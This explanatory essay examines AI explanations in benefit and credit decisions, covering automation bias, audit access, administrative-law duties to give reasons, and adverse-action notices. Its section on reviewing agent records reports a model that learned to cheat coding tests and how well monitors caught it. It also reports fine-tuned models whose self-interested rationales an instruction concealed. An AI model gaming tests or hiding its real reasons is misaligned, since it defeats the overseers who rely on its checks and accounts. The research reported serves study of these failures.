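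*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 radiologists on 20 cases each, with or without advice from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. But GPT-4 was more accurate when it wrote out its steps. On cases where every format was equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the short output. Much of the gain may therefore have come from more accurate advice rather than from radiologists checking it better.

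Most of these results fit Fok and Weld's argument, though whether an explanation can be verified also depends on the reader. On this evidence, the official would probably do better with the whole savings rule, the bank statement and the compensation letter than with a well-written paragraph arguing for refusal.

### Automation bias

People may fail to check even when they could. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) describes two kinds of error it causes. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when an official overlooks Ms A's compensation because the assistant never mentioned it. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, for example by signing the refusal.

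Estimates of how much bad AI advice harms reviewers' accuracy vary widely. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced rated 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These differences don't isolate the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct ones may have raised accuracy. The suggestions were also wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than a system in clinical use would be.

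*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathology experts' judgments before and after they saw AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, the experts changed a correct judgment to a wrong one. In another 29, the advice led them to correct a mistake. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those with good advice, so the rate among those with bad advice must have been higher.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in three Dutch studies with 2,854 participants, who were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's when deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. In the one study of civil servants, participants were less likely to follow the algorithm, which the researchers link to a recent scandal over an algorithm that flagged childcare benefit claims. But comparing algorithmic with human advice can't show whether people accept bad advice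 from either source. Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' diagnoses about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a person.

The bias seems to depend heavily on effort and motivation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used paid online workers with little at stake. The International AI Safety Report describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Training may not be enough to prevent the bias. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave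 them wrong advice, though the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

A public body can't apply a percentage from any of these studies to its own officials. It could measure how often they catch wrong recommendations by adding some old claims with known errors to their normal workload.

### Records too long to read

An AI agent, which plans its own steps, searches databases and runs code, can produce a record that nobody has time to check. At 250 words a minute, reading 200,000 words of reasoning and results from one task would take more than 13 hours. Lotz and Wenzel (2026) conclude in *Research with AI Agents* that such records are usually too long for human review. Developers therefore often have a second model read them and flag anything suspicious.

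Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. GPT-4o caught about 95% of the cheating when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 60% when it could see only the model's actions. o3 did even better as a monitor in METR's tests on maths clues.

Weaker models are less reliable reviewers. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) asked models to judge answers to factual questions. Only 23.2% of the answers were correct, but Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, approved 57.8% of them. Even if it approved every correct answer, it must have approved at least 45% of the wrong ones. It approved still more when it could read the reasoning behind the answers, probably because reasoning built on an early mistake can be consistent from then on. Weak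 models looked like good judges on easy maths questions because they approved nearly everything and about 94% of the answers were right.

A reviewer who reads only what the second model flags relies on that model to catch mistakes and on the agent to have written down whatever mattered. The reviewer can check how often the model misses mistakes by planting known ones in old records and by reading a random sample of the records it passed. If 200 sampled records contain no serious error, the rate of serious errors among all passed records is probably below 1.5%. Sampling takes time, but far less than reading every record.

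Another option is to make the record easier to check. Lotz and Wenzel describe a cancer-care system that uses separate programs to analyse images and search databases and ties each intermediate step to a named source. A doctor can then check a single step without reconstructing the whole line of reasoning.

### What each level of access allows

Reviewers can't find some errors from the record alone. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three main kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal activations. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and tested the system, such as its training data, code and internal evaluations. Dividing these categories further is useful for the justifications an official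 or a court might receive.

| Access | What an outsider can do | What this tests |
|---|---|---|
| One output and the case file | Read the rule, open the sources, redo the calculation | Whether a citation supports the claim, whether a rule trace matches the law, whether the output is right |
| Repeated queries | Change one fact or document and run the system again | Whether a stated factor affects the output, whether the model used a source, how often it is wrong |
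| Raw reasoning and logs | Compare the reasoning with the answer, and the log with the original documents | Written reasoning and provenance records |
| Weights and activations | Change internal components and measure the effect | Mechanistic explanations |
| Training data, code and internal documents | Examine how the developer trained and tested the system | Claims about training, and whether published error rates apply to the case |

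The levels of access are not strictly ranked, because a lawyer with an internal memo about the training data may find a serious problem that a specialist with the weights would miss. Ms A needs only the access in the top row to show that the refusal was wrong. A charity that suspects that the assistant treats certain addresses differently needs at least the access in the second row.

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors with access to the weights can search for failures much more thoroughly than with queries alone, because they can use the model's internal numbers to guide them. Developers worry that wider access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run tests on the weights without copying them, either through a restricted remote interface or on secure premises. They also want auditors to publish what access they had, since finding no problem means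 little if the auditors could send only a few hundred queries.

Audits of leading models have since moved somewhat beyond black-box access. In *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025), METR reports that OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning and gave it background information about the model, much of which METR had to take on trust. METR also discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication.

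### Explanations chosen by one side

In a dispute, the party that supplies the explanation usually has an interest in the outcome. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al., 2022) argues that explanations computed after a decision do little to resolve such disputes. It mainly criticizes feature attribution, which divides a model's score among its inputs, such as income or debt. The many methods for calculating this division, each with its own settings, often give different results for the same decision. No agreed standard establishes which result is right, so a company can choose the one that suits it without stating anything false.

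Suppose a model flags a benefit claim for a fraud check only if the claimant has recently moved and also has a joint bank account. It gives such claims a score of 100 and all others 0. The public body can explain a flagged claim by comparing it with a different kind of claim:

| The flagged claim compared with | Points due to the move | Points due to the joint account |
|---|---|---|
| A claimant with a joint account who hasn't moved | 100 | 0 |
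| A claimant who has moved but has no joint account | 0 | 100 |

The arithmetic in both rows is correct. If migrants are overrepresented among recent movers, the body may prefer the second comparison, which attributes the whole score to the joint account. A claimant who received only that explanation couldn't discover that moving house mattered just as much.

Bordt and colleagues add that a claimant needs access to the model to test the public body's explanation, but with enough access to do that, the claimant can investigate the model directly and has little need for the explanation. Even if a regulator prescribed the explanation method and its settings, the public body would still design the model and could do so with that method in mind.

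This argument is convincing for disputes, but such explanations still have uses. A developer looking for faults in its own model has no reason to pick a flattering explanation. Even in a dispute, a definite explanation commits whoever gives it to a claim others can test. If the body says moving house plays no part, an independent tester can take 200 old claims from people with joint accounts, run each one with and without a recent move, and count the flags. In this example, every claim would get a flag with the move and none without it, which would refute the body's statement.

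The tester would have to choose the claims and the changes, because a body that chose them itself could leave out the cases where its explanation fails. The tester would also need evidence that the test ran on the model version used for the original decisions.

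## Must the reasons given be the real reasons? Public authorities in law

Courts have long dealt with explanations from interested parties. By the time a claimant sues a public authority, the authority's lawyers may have thought of a better reason for the decision than the officials had when they made it. Judges must then decide whether to accept the better reason, and whether to ask what the officials were really thinking. American federal courts have answered both questions in some detail, and lawyers are now applying those answers to AI.

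### The reasons an agency gave when it acted

The leading case on late reasons is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought preferred shares in it while the Commission, which regulates securities markets, was considering their plans to reorganise the company. The Commission found no fraud, but it refused to let the managers exchange these shares for shares in the new company, as other holders could, and made them give the shares up for what they had paid plus 4% interest. The reason it gave was that courts already prohibited people in a position of trust from making such purchases.

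In fact, the courts had no such rule for managers who bought openly and at a fair price. Before the Supreme Court, the Commission's lawyers relied instead on the agency's long experience of how managers can exploit a reorganisation. The Court agreed that Congress had given the Commission broad powers to deal with such abuses. But it refused to uphold the order on a ground the Commission had not relied on when making it, and sent the case back. The Commission then reached the same result based on its experience, and the Court upheld the new order in 1947.

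Judges do not treat Congress or lower courts this way. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that the Supreme Court regularly upholds laws on grounds Congress never stated, and that an appeal court may affirm a judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons. In *Chenery*, the Court explained that some choices belong to the agency alone, so a judge who supplied the missing reason would be making the agency's choice for it. Justice Black, who dissented, complained that the Court was only requiring the Commission to use more words. The outcome in 1947 suggests he had a point, although the second order did rest on a policy judgment that the Commission itself had made.

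An agency can give a reason in time and still give a bad one. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, reviewed the government's decision to drop a rule that required airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. Manufacturers planned to fit nearly all cars with automatic belts that people could easily detach, so the road safety agency concluded that the rule would do little good. It had not considered simply requiring airbags, and the Court found its explanation inadequate. An agency has to examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. Its decision will normally fail if it

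- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider,
- ignored an important aspect of the problem,
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or
- gave one too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

Judges may not substitute their own policy views for the agency's, and they will uphold a poorly written decision if they can reasonably follow the agency's reasoning. In *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, Pierce (2026) notes that courts have applied a duty of this kind for more than a century and presents its future as a choice between a textual and a pragmatic approach.

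Suppose American federal law governed Ms A's grant, and the agency's refusal letter gave only one reason, that her savings exceeded the limit. The agency would have ignored an important aspect of the problem, the exception for recent injury compensation. Its lawyers couldn't defend the refusal by arguing for the first time in court that she had sent her form in late. Nobody would need to find out how the assistant produced its recommendation to establish either point.

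### Looking behind the stated reasons

American courts generally protect officials from questions about what was in their minds. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), livestock market agencies challenged rates set by the Secretary of Agriculture. The trial court let them question him about how he had reached his conclusions, including how thoroughly he had studied the record and what he discussed with his subordinates. The Supreme Court held that this was improper, because courts and agencies should respect each other's independence.

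That protection has a limit, which the government reached in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Court found that the evidence supported his choice and that he had explained it reasonably. But more than 12,000 pages of internal documents, along with other evidence, showed how he had arrived at it:

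1. Ross began working towards the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he had voting rights in mind.
2. His policy director did not know why he wanted the question, but saw it as his task to "find the best rationale".
3. Officials looked for another agency that would request the data.
4. Ross contacted the Attorney General himself, and the Justice Department eventually made the request.

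No single step was improper, but together they showed a significant mismatch between the decision and the reason Ross gave for it. The Court sent the decision back and wrote, "Accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise" (quoted in the law firm Steptoe's *Supreme Court Agrees with Judge Furman That Census Citizenship Question Was Added*). Justice Samuel Alito disagreed. WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* reports his view that federal judges have no authority to ask whether the stated reasons were Ross's "only reasons or his real reasons".

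The majority left the general protection in place. Courts normally look only at the explanation an agency gave at the time and the record behind it. They can't reject a stated reason just because officials also had unstated ones, including political ones, and they may inquire into officials' thinking only on a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. American law therefore requires reasons that the agency adopted when it acted, that the evidence supports, and that the record doesn't show to be a pretext, but it doesn't require a full history of what caused the decision. Ross could probably have lawfully added the question for several reasons, as long as voting rights had been a significant one.

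### Applying these rules to a model's explanation

In *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, Ping derives a stricter rule for AI, under which a tool that makes government decisions has to use the evidence accurately, explain its decisions in enough detail for someone to replicate them, and describe the process it actually followed. The third requirement comes from *Chenery*, which generally bars agencies from relying on justifications they produce afterwards. Ping doubts that chain of thought is reliable enough yet. Models that reason in writing may change course at the last moment or struggle to choose between several valid lines of reasoning. Writing out the steps also raises a model's confidence, which makes it harder to detect invented facts.

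It doesn't follow from *Chenery* that an AI system's explanations must be faithful, because lawyers and AI researchers mean different things by "post hoc". A court calls a reason post hoc if the agency first offers it after acting, whereas a researcher calls it post hoc if it played no part in producing the output, even if the model wrote it a second later. Suppose the assistant recommends refusing Ms A because of her address but writes that her savings exceed the limit. The official reads the file, agrees about the savings and signs a letter that gives this reason. The model's reason was post hoc in the researcher's sense, but *Chenery* would not rule it out, because it was the official's real reason and the agency gave it when it acted. The refusal would instead fail under *State Farm*, because the reason doesn't take the exception into account.

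*Department of Commerce* gives Ping better support when nobody at the agency has formed a view. If the official signs without reading the file, the letter gives a reason that no official acted on. The position is worse if the agency has already decided to refuse and then prompts the model to write the best case for refusal, which is much the same task Ross's policy director set himself. The run log would contain that prompt, but a claimant might not get to see it. A court could treat prompts as internal deliberations, and in the census case the government had agreed to add such material to the record.

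The reasons for shielding officials' thinking from examination apply poorly to software, though. Letting a claimant's expert rerun the assistant with a different address doesn't take up a minister's time or intrude on anyone's private thoughts. Courts could therefore allow such tests without weakening *Morgan*, although the supplier might still object on confidentiality grounds.

Even an official who reads every file may rely on the assistant for some tasks, such as searching for exceptions. Ascher and Lewis argue in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that the agency then has to defend its choice of tool. American courts already require agencies that base rules on mathematical models to explain a model's assumptions and methods, and to defend any aspect that someone challenges. For a language model, the agency would have to explain how it chose the model,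 wrote the prompts and checked the outputs, and why it considers the results reliable.

Ascher and Lewis write mainly about how agencies draft regulations. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration created to cut spending, proposed using AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations. Its plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment. Ascher and Lewis argue that agencies have a duty to deliberate, and that if an agency rubber-stamps a model's choice, a court may find its reasons contrived. They add that a prompt may lock a model into the premises it was given, whereas an opinionated official can still change their mind. They call their analysis provisional and leave open how far these standards apply when people do more of the work.

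Agencies can defend some uses of AI more easily than others. In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, Coglianese describes asking ChatGPT whether the Environmental Protection Agency should tighten its air quality standard for ozone. ChatGPT recommended a cut from 70 to 60 parts per billion and gave plausible reasons. The agency couldn't lawfully rely on that answer alone. Nor could it validate the answer by counting how often the model is right, because it sets just one national standard for each pollutant. It would still have to compare the consequences of different standards. An agency can test a narrow tool for a repeatable task by comparing the tool's results with real outcomes or with people's decisions. If the tool does better than people, Coglianese thinks deliberately refusing to use it would almost certainly be arbitrary.

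Coglianese distinguishes between kinds of tool, but the task seems to matter more. A public body can test a general-purpose assistant on thousands of old grant claims, so this use resembles his narrow tools more than the ozone example. The tests would have to include enough claims that depend on an exception, since high overall accuracy can hide errors in those.

### Does a person have to do the thinking?

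Validation can show that a system is usually right without showing that anyone considered a particular claim. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, Pasquale (2025) considers this a serious defect. He accepts automation in simple, low-stakes cases, such as an online application for a fishing licence, if people can appeal to a human. In many other cases, he wants a human reasoner to respond to the claimant's arguments.

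One of his examples is Nevada, where the employment department planned to use a Google cloud service in unemployment appeals. The software would draft a recommendation from the hearing transcript and documents, and a human referee would sign or revise it. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. If a referee disagreed with the software, the department would investigate the discrepancy, which might discourage referees from disagreeing. Experts also warned that a court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's. A claimant could then be stuck with a factual error that the software made and a hurried referee overlooked.

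Australian courts sometimes require decision-makers to think about the material before them as well as give reasons. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), a minister had to consider representations about a plan to build on land that Aboriginal women held sacred, but he relied on a summary. In passages Pasquale quotes, Justice Burchett held that staff could help the minister find out what the documents contained, but that he had to apply his own mind to them and weigh them. Justice Kiefel said that a minister who reads only a summary is considering somebody else's view of the representations. An official who read only the assistant's summary of Ms A's file would be open to the same objection. But the duty came from a statute that required the minister to consider the representations, so it doesn't automatically bind every official who signs a decision.

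Judges can't observe an official's thinking, but they can sometimes tell how much time the official had for it. In *Carrascalao* (2017), an immigration minister had more than 700 pages of material on two men and spent at most 43 minutes on the two cases combined before cancelling their visas. The court held that this was too little time for the active thought the law required. A log of when a Nevada referee opened the file and signed the ruling would provide similar evidence.

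Pasquale also argues that a language model only predicts words and has no experience of hardship, so it can't appreciate what a refusal would mean to a claimant. That may be a good reason to involve a person in decisions about someone's livelihood, but it doesn't show that people make fewer mistakes. Officials involved in these decisions may also defer to the software. Pasquale cites the legal scholar Adam Samaha, who considered "thoughtfulness audits" of officials but had doubts about them, partly because rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify.

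### Reasons and opaque systems in Europe

The EU's founding treaties require its institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts, and its Charter of Fundamental Rights makes this part of the right to good administration. EU courts expect reasons clear enough for the person affected to understand the decision and for judges to review it. As under *Chenery*, an institution normally has to give its reasons with the decision and can't supply them for the first time in court. Judges can also annul a decision for misuse of powers if objective and consistent evidence shows that the institution acted mainly for a purpose other than the one the law allows. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* examines how the duty to give reasons applies when EU bodies use AI to inform their decisions, and concludes that the duty is a useful starting point but leaves several aspects unclear. Data-protection law adds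 separate rights to information.

In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered the opacity of self-learning systems in Case C-817/19, which concerned a directive on screening air passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. The directive allows authorities to compare passengers' data with "pre-determined" criteria. The Court held that "pre-determined" excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. It added that the opacity of such technology might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, and so might deprive that person of an effective remedy in court. The Court was interpreting only one directive, and its ruling doesn't ban machine learning throughout government. But the right to a remedy comes from the Charter, so a claimant could raise the same concern about other opaque systems wherever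 EU law applies.

France's Constitutional Council had taken a similar position in decision 2018-765 DC. It was reviewing a law that let public authorities base more individual decisions on an algorithm alone, and it approved this change subject to safeguards. The authority must keep control of the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm in their case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval may not be the only basis for such a decision.

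Most language models would not obviously fall under either restriction on self-learning systems, because their weights don't change between claims unless the supplier changes them. The French duty to explain would be harder to meet. An authority can't give a detailed account of how a model handled a claim if the only complete account is billions of multiplications, or if the supplier has replaced the model without telling anyone. The authority would have a better chance of meeting the duty if the model only extracted facts and the authority's own explicit rules decided the claim.

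English law gives authorities more leeway on when they give reasons. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2025) explains that public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, although a statute or fairness may require them. An authority that had to give reasons at the time can't ordinarily change or expand them later. If it gave none, courts have sometimes accepted a later explanation. Sales thinks that in principle they should be more open to this when software makes the decision, because producing reasons immediately may slow the system down. He also says judges should examine late reasons carefully, especially when the responsible official can't explain the system's result.

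This approach could reward authorities for giving no reasons when they decide. They may be able to compose a better reason after the claimant has sued than the poor one another authority gave at the time and may now have to defend. Judges could reduce the problem by accepting late reasons only if records from the time of the decision support them.

Sales also asks who made the decision. If Parliament gave a power to a particular official, courts can't assume that the official may hand it to software. Using AI as an aid is safer, provided the official has considered all the relevant data, has the authority and competence to reach a different result, and exercises more than token oversight. A claimant will usually struggle to prove that an opaque system is faulty. Sales therefore suggests that if there are signs of a systemic problem, courts could require the authority, which has the information,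 to explain how the system works and what results it produces.

### Do people meet the same standard?

Officials may not know their own reasons either. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment in which passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked. Researchers who plant hints in a model's prompt similarly find that its explanation can omit a hint that influenced its answer.

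In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* (2019), Zerilli and colleagues cited evidence about human decisions and argued that some proposals for explainable AI set the bar too high, possibly because their supporters overestimate how transparent people are. Officials justify decisions in terms of facts, aims and rules, and nobody asks them to explain what their neurons did. Zerilli and colleagues would accept the same level of explanation from software, so on their view Ms A does not need an account of the attention heads in layer 15.

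Günther and Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making: For a Double Standard of Transparency* (2022) that people should sometimes demand more transparency from algorithms than from humans, with automated transport as an example.

Benefit decisions may be another, partly because of their scale. An official with an unnoticed prejudice might handle 500 claims a year while colleagues with different prejudices handle the rest, but an assistant with the same fault could affect all 100,000 claims in the system in the same direction. A model's stated reasons are also weaker evidence of how it decided than an official's are. Judges have some idea of how people think, and an official who lies to a court risks punishment. A language model can learn to write an official's reasons without learning to decide as an official does. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described the schoolbook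 method of addition while adding in another way.

Tests are also much easier to run on software. An official can't forget the first decision and the colleague's note and then decide Ms A's claim afresh, but someone with access to the assistant can rerun the claim without the note in minutes. An irrelevant factor shouldn't decide a claim, whether an official or an assistant handles it. Better evidence is available about the assistant, so it is reasonable to ask for it.

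Zerilli and colleagues still have the better argument about single decisions. If an official has read the file and the refusal follows from the rules, demanding a complete account of the assistant's computation would add little. It could also lead the body to keep a slower process that makes more mistakes. A stricter standard makes most sense for the system as a whole, where the body can meet it by testing the system on many claims.

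### Accounts owed to a forum

If ordinary reasons are enough for a single decision, a model's own text might be enough too, even if it doesn't faithfully describe how the model reached its output. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) defends a version of this idea. On its view of accountability, an actor answers to a forum, such as a court, which judges the actor's explanation and not the hidden process behind it. The paper therefore proposes treating a model as a "proxy actor" and its stated rationale as its account, even if the rationale is post hoc. The proposal is meant to help auditors trace harmful behaviour back to the choices of the people who built the system, and it doesn't imply that the model is legally or morally responsible.

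They tested this by fine-tuning three small models on social rules collected from online discussions, or on versions they had rewritten to favour self-interest. The models then faced dilemmas such as whether to tell a job applicant that a less qualified person got the job through favouritism. After training on the rewritten rules, a LLaMA model gave self-interested justifications, such as protecting a reputation, in 85% of a hand-coded sample. When it had a standing instruction that favoured honesty and fairness, it appealed to moral principles instead in all the sampled justifications.

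These rationales carried information about the model's training, but a single instruction hid it. The instruction may have changed the model's choices as well as its reasons. Either way, a reviewer who reads a rationale also needs to see the model's instructions.

Nguyen and colleagues found another problem in a larger set of 1,819 cases. In 63.4% of them, the LLaMA model trained on the rewritten rules broke the reference norm but acted consistently with the rule it stated, compared with 8.3% for the original model. Two AI judges agreed only weakly on whether rule and action matched, so the exact share is uncertain. The concern is still reasonable, because people find a coherent defence of a harmful act harder to contest than a muddled one.

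Courts mostly judge the account in front of them. In the census case, though, the Supreme Court rejected a coherent and reasonable account because the internal record contradicted it. A model also faces no penalty for a false account, so a public body that relies on the model's rationale has to adopt it and take responsibility for it.

### Which justifications could satisfy each rule

| Rule | What could satisfy it | What would not be enough |
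|---|---|---|
| Reasons given at the time (*Chenery*, the EU duty) | Written reasoning, a cited rule or a rule trace that the official adopts in the decision | A mechanistic explanation that a specialist produces for the appeal |
| A rational link from facts to decision (*State Farm*) | A rule trace or a direct check that covers the exceptions | A provenance record alone |
| No contrived reasons (*Department of Commerce*) | Dated prompts, drafts and notes that fit the stated reason | Written reasoning alone |
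| A defence of the model (Ascher and Lewis) | Error rates on similar claims, with a record of the version tested | One overall accuracy figure |
| Active consideration (*Tickner*) | An official who reads and weighs the claimant's case | Anything the assistant writes |
| Stable criteria and an intelligible explanation (C-817/19, the French decision) | Explicit rules that change only with the authority's approval, and a rule trace | A model that the supplier can change without notice |

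A mechanistic explanation may disprove what an authority tells a court about its AI assistant, but it can't serve as a lawful ground for the refusal, because the officials never relied on anything inside the network.

If the payment had been 14 months old, the official could have read the compensation letter, applied the exception and explained the refusal in three sentences. That would satisfy *Chenery*, *State Farm* and *Tickner*. Nobody would have to defend the model, because the decision would not depend on it.

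## Credit refusals and the duty to name the factors actually scored

When an American lender refuses a loan because of a computer score, the reasons in its letter have to be factors that the scoring system actually used. By contrast, under *Chenery*, an official who has read Ms A's file can adopt a reason that played no part in the assistant's recommendation.

The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which also prohibits discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, applies the Act through Regulation B and publishes an official commentary on the regulation. A lender must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give the applicant its specific principal reasons or explain how to obtain them. Under the commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, these reasons must "relate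 to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

How this works depends on who or what made the decision:

- If a scoring system refused the loan, the reasons may include only factors it scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one.
- If a person refused it, the reasons must be factors in the applicant's record that this person actually reviewed.
- If the applicant passed the scoring stage and a person then refused, the reasons must come from the person's review, even if the system had scored the same factors.
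- If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggered an automatic refusal, the lender must name it.

The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. A notice can therefore be faithful and lawful while giving the applicant no reason to think the refusal was right.

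### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with lenders whose algorithms were too complex for them to identify the specific reasons for a refusal. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reports that the Bureau said lenders may not use such algorithms if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons.

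The Bureau went further in Circular 2023-03 (Federal Register, 2024), warning lenders not to tick the closest reason on the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms if it wasn't the real one. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believed the profession mattered because of future earnings. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history".

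The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. It said in the Federal Register (2025) that it was cutting back its enforcement and now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It said the withdrawals were "not necessarily final". It also said its past guidance had often gone beyond the statutes, but neither circular was among its examples.

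The withdrawal did not change the duty, because circulars never imposed legal requirements on lenders, as the CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* explains. The Act still requires specific reasons, and the commentary still requires those reasons to describe the factors actually considered or scored. The warning about ticking the closest reason also came from Regulation B's notes on the sample forms. The Bureau amended Regulation B in 2026, but the changes that Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes concern discrimination claims, statements that discourage applicants, and special lending programmes.

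The Bureau may be less likely to act against lenders now, but applicants can also sue under the Act. NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. But a notice may support fewer discrimination claims than before, because the amended regulation no longer recognises claims based only on a neutral policy's disproportionate effect on a protected group. Some state laws and the Fair Housing Act may still allow those claims.

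### Two lawful answers for one applicant

Even with a simple scorecard, the principal reasons for a refusal depend on whom the applicant is compared with. The commentary describes two ways a lender can choose them. It can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or it can use the average of all applicants instead.

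In an invented example, a lender gives more points for lower risk and requires at least 95 to approve a loan. An applicant scores 20 for credit history, 30 for debt and 15 for recent inquiries, which are other lenders' checks on the applicant's record. The total is 65, so the lender refuses the loan.

| Factor | Applicant's score | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
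|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 20 | 28 | 8 | 45 | 25 |
| Debt | 30 | 45 | 15 | 47 | 17 |
| Recent inquiries | 15 | 25 | 10 | 26 | 11 |

The applicant's main problem is debt when compared with people near the pass mark, and credit history when compared with all applicants. Both answers are accurate, and the commentary permits both. If the lender lists two reasons, it will name debt and inquiries under the first comparison, or credit history and debt under the second.

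The comparison with people near the pass mark is probably more useful to someone who wants to apply again, because those people's scores were just good enough. But improving the score for either main reason alone would not change the decision. Raising the debt score to 45 would bring the total to 80, and raising the credit history score to 45 would bring it to 90. A "principal reason" in this sense is the largest gap, which may not be large enough to explain the whole refusal.

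Some lenders instead measure how far each factor's score falls below its maximum, according to *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the nonprofit research organisation FinRegLab wrote after discussions with banks. One advantage is that the reasons don't change when the lender moves its pass mark. Suppose the maximum scores are 60 for credit history, 55 for debt and 50 for inquiries. The shortfalls are then 40, 25 and 35, so the top two reasons are credit history and inquiries, a third combination. The commentary accepts other methods only if their results are "substantially similar" to those of one of the two it describes. It doesn't define the phrase, and a lender might struggle to defend this result.

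A lender using a scorecard with three factors could avoid the problem by listing all three. That doesn't work for a model with hundreds of factors, because the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant.

### Shapley values

A scorecard shows how many points each factor contributed. In a more complex model, the effect of one factor may depend on the others, so the lender needs a way to divide the score among the factors. FinRegLab reports that lenders increasingly use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its players.

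Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe a version developed at the bank Wells Fargo. It compares the refused applicant with a baseline, such as an applicant the model would approve:

1. Start with the baseline applicant's data.
2. Replace one factor at a time with the refused applicant's value, and record how much the score changes at each step.
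3. Do this for every possible order of the factors, and average the changes for each factor.

The averages add up to the whole difference between the two scores.

Suppose a model deducts 40 points from anyone who has both changed jobs and taken out a loan in the past six months. Either one alone costs nothing. The refused applicant has done both and the baseline applicant has done neither. Whichever factor comes first changes nothing, and whichever comes second costs 40 points. With two factors there are two orders, so

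share of the job change = ½ × (40 − 0) + ½ × (0 − 0) = 20

The first bracket is the number of points lost by adding the job change when the loan is present, and the second is the number lost when the loan is absent. The same calculation attributes a loss of 20 points to the loan.

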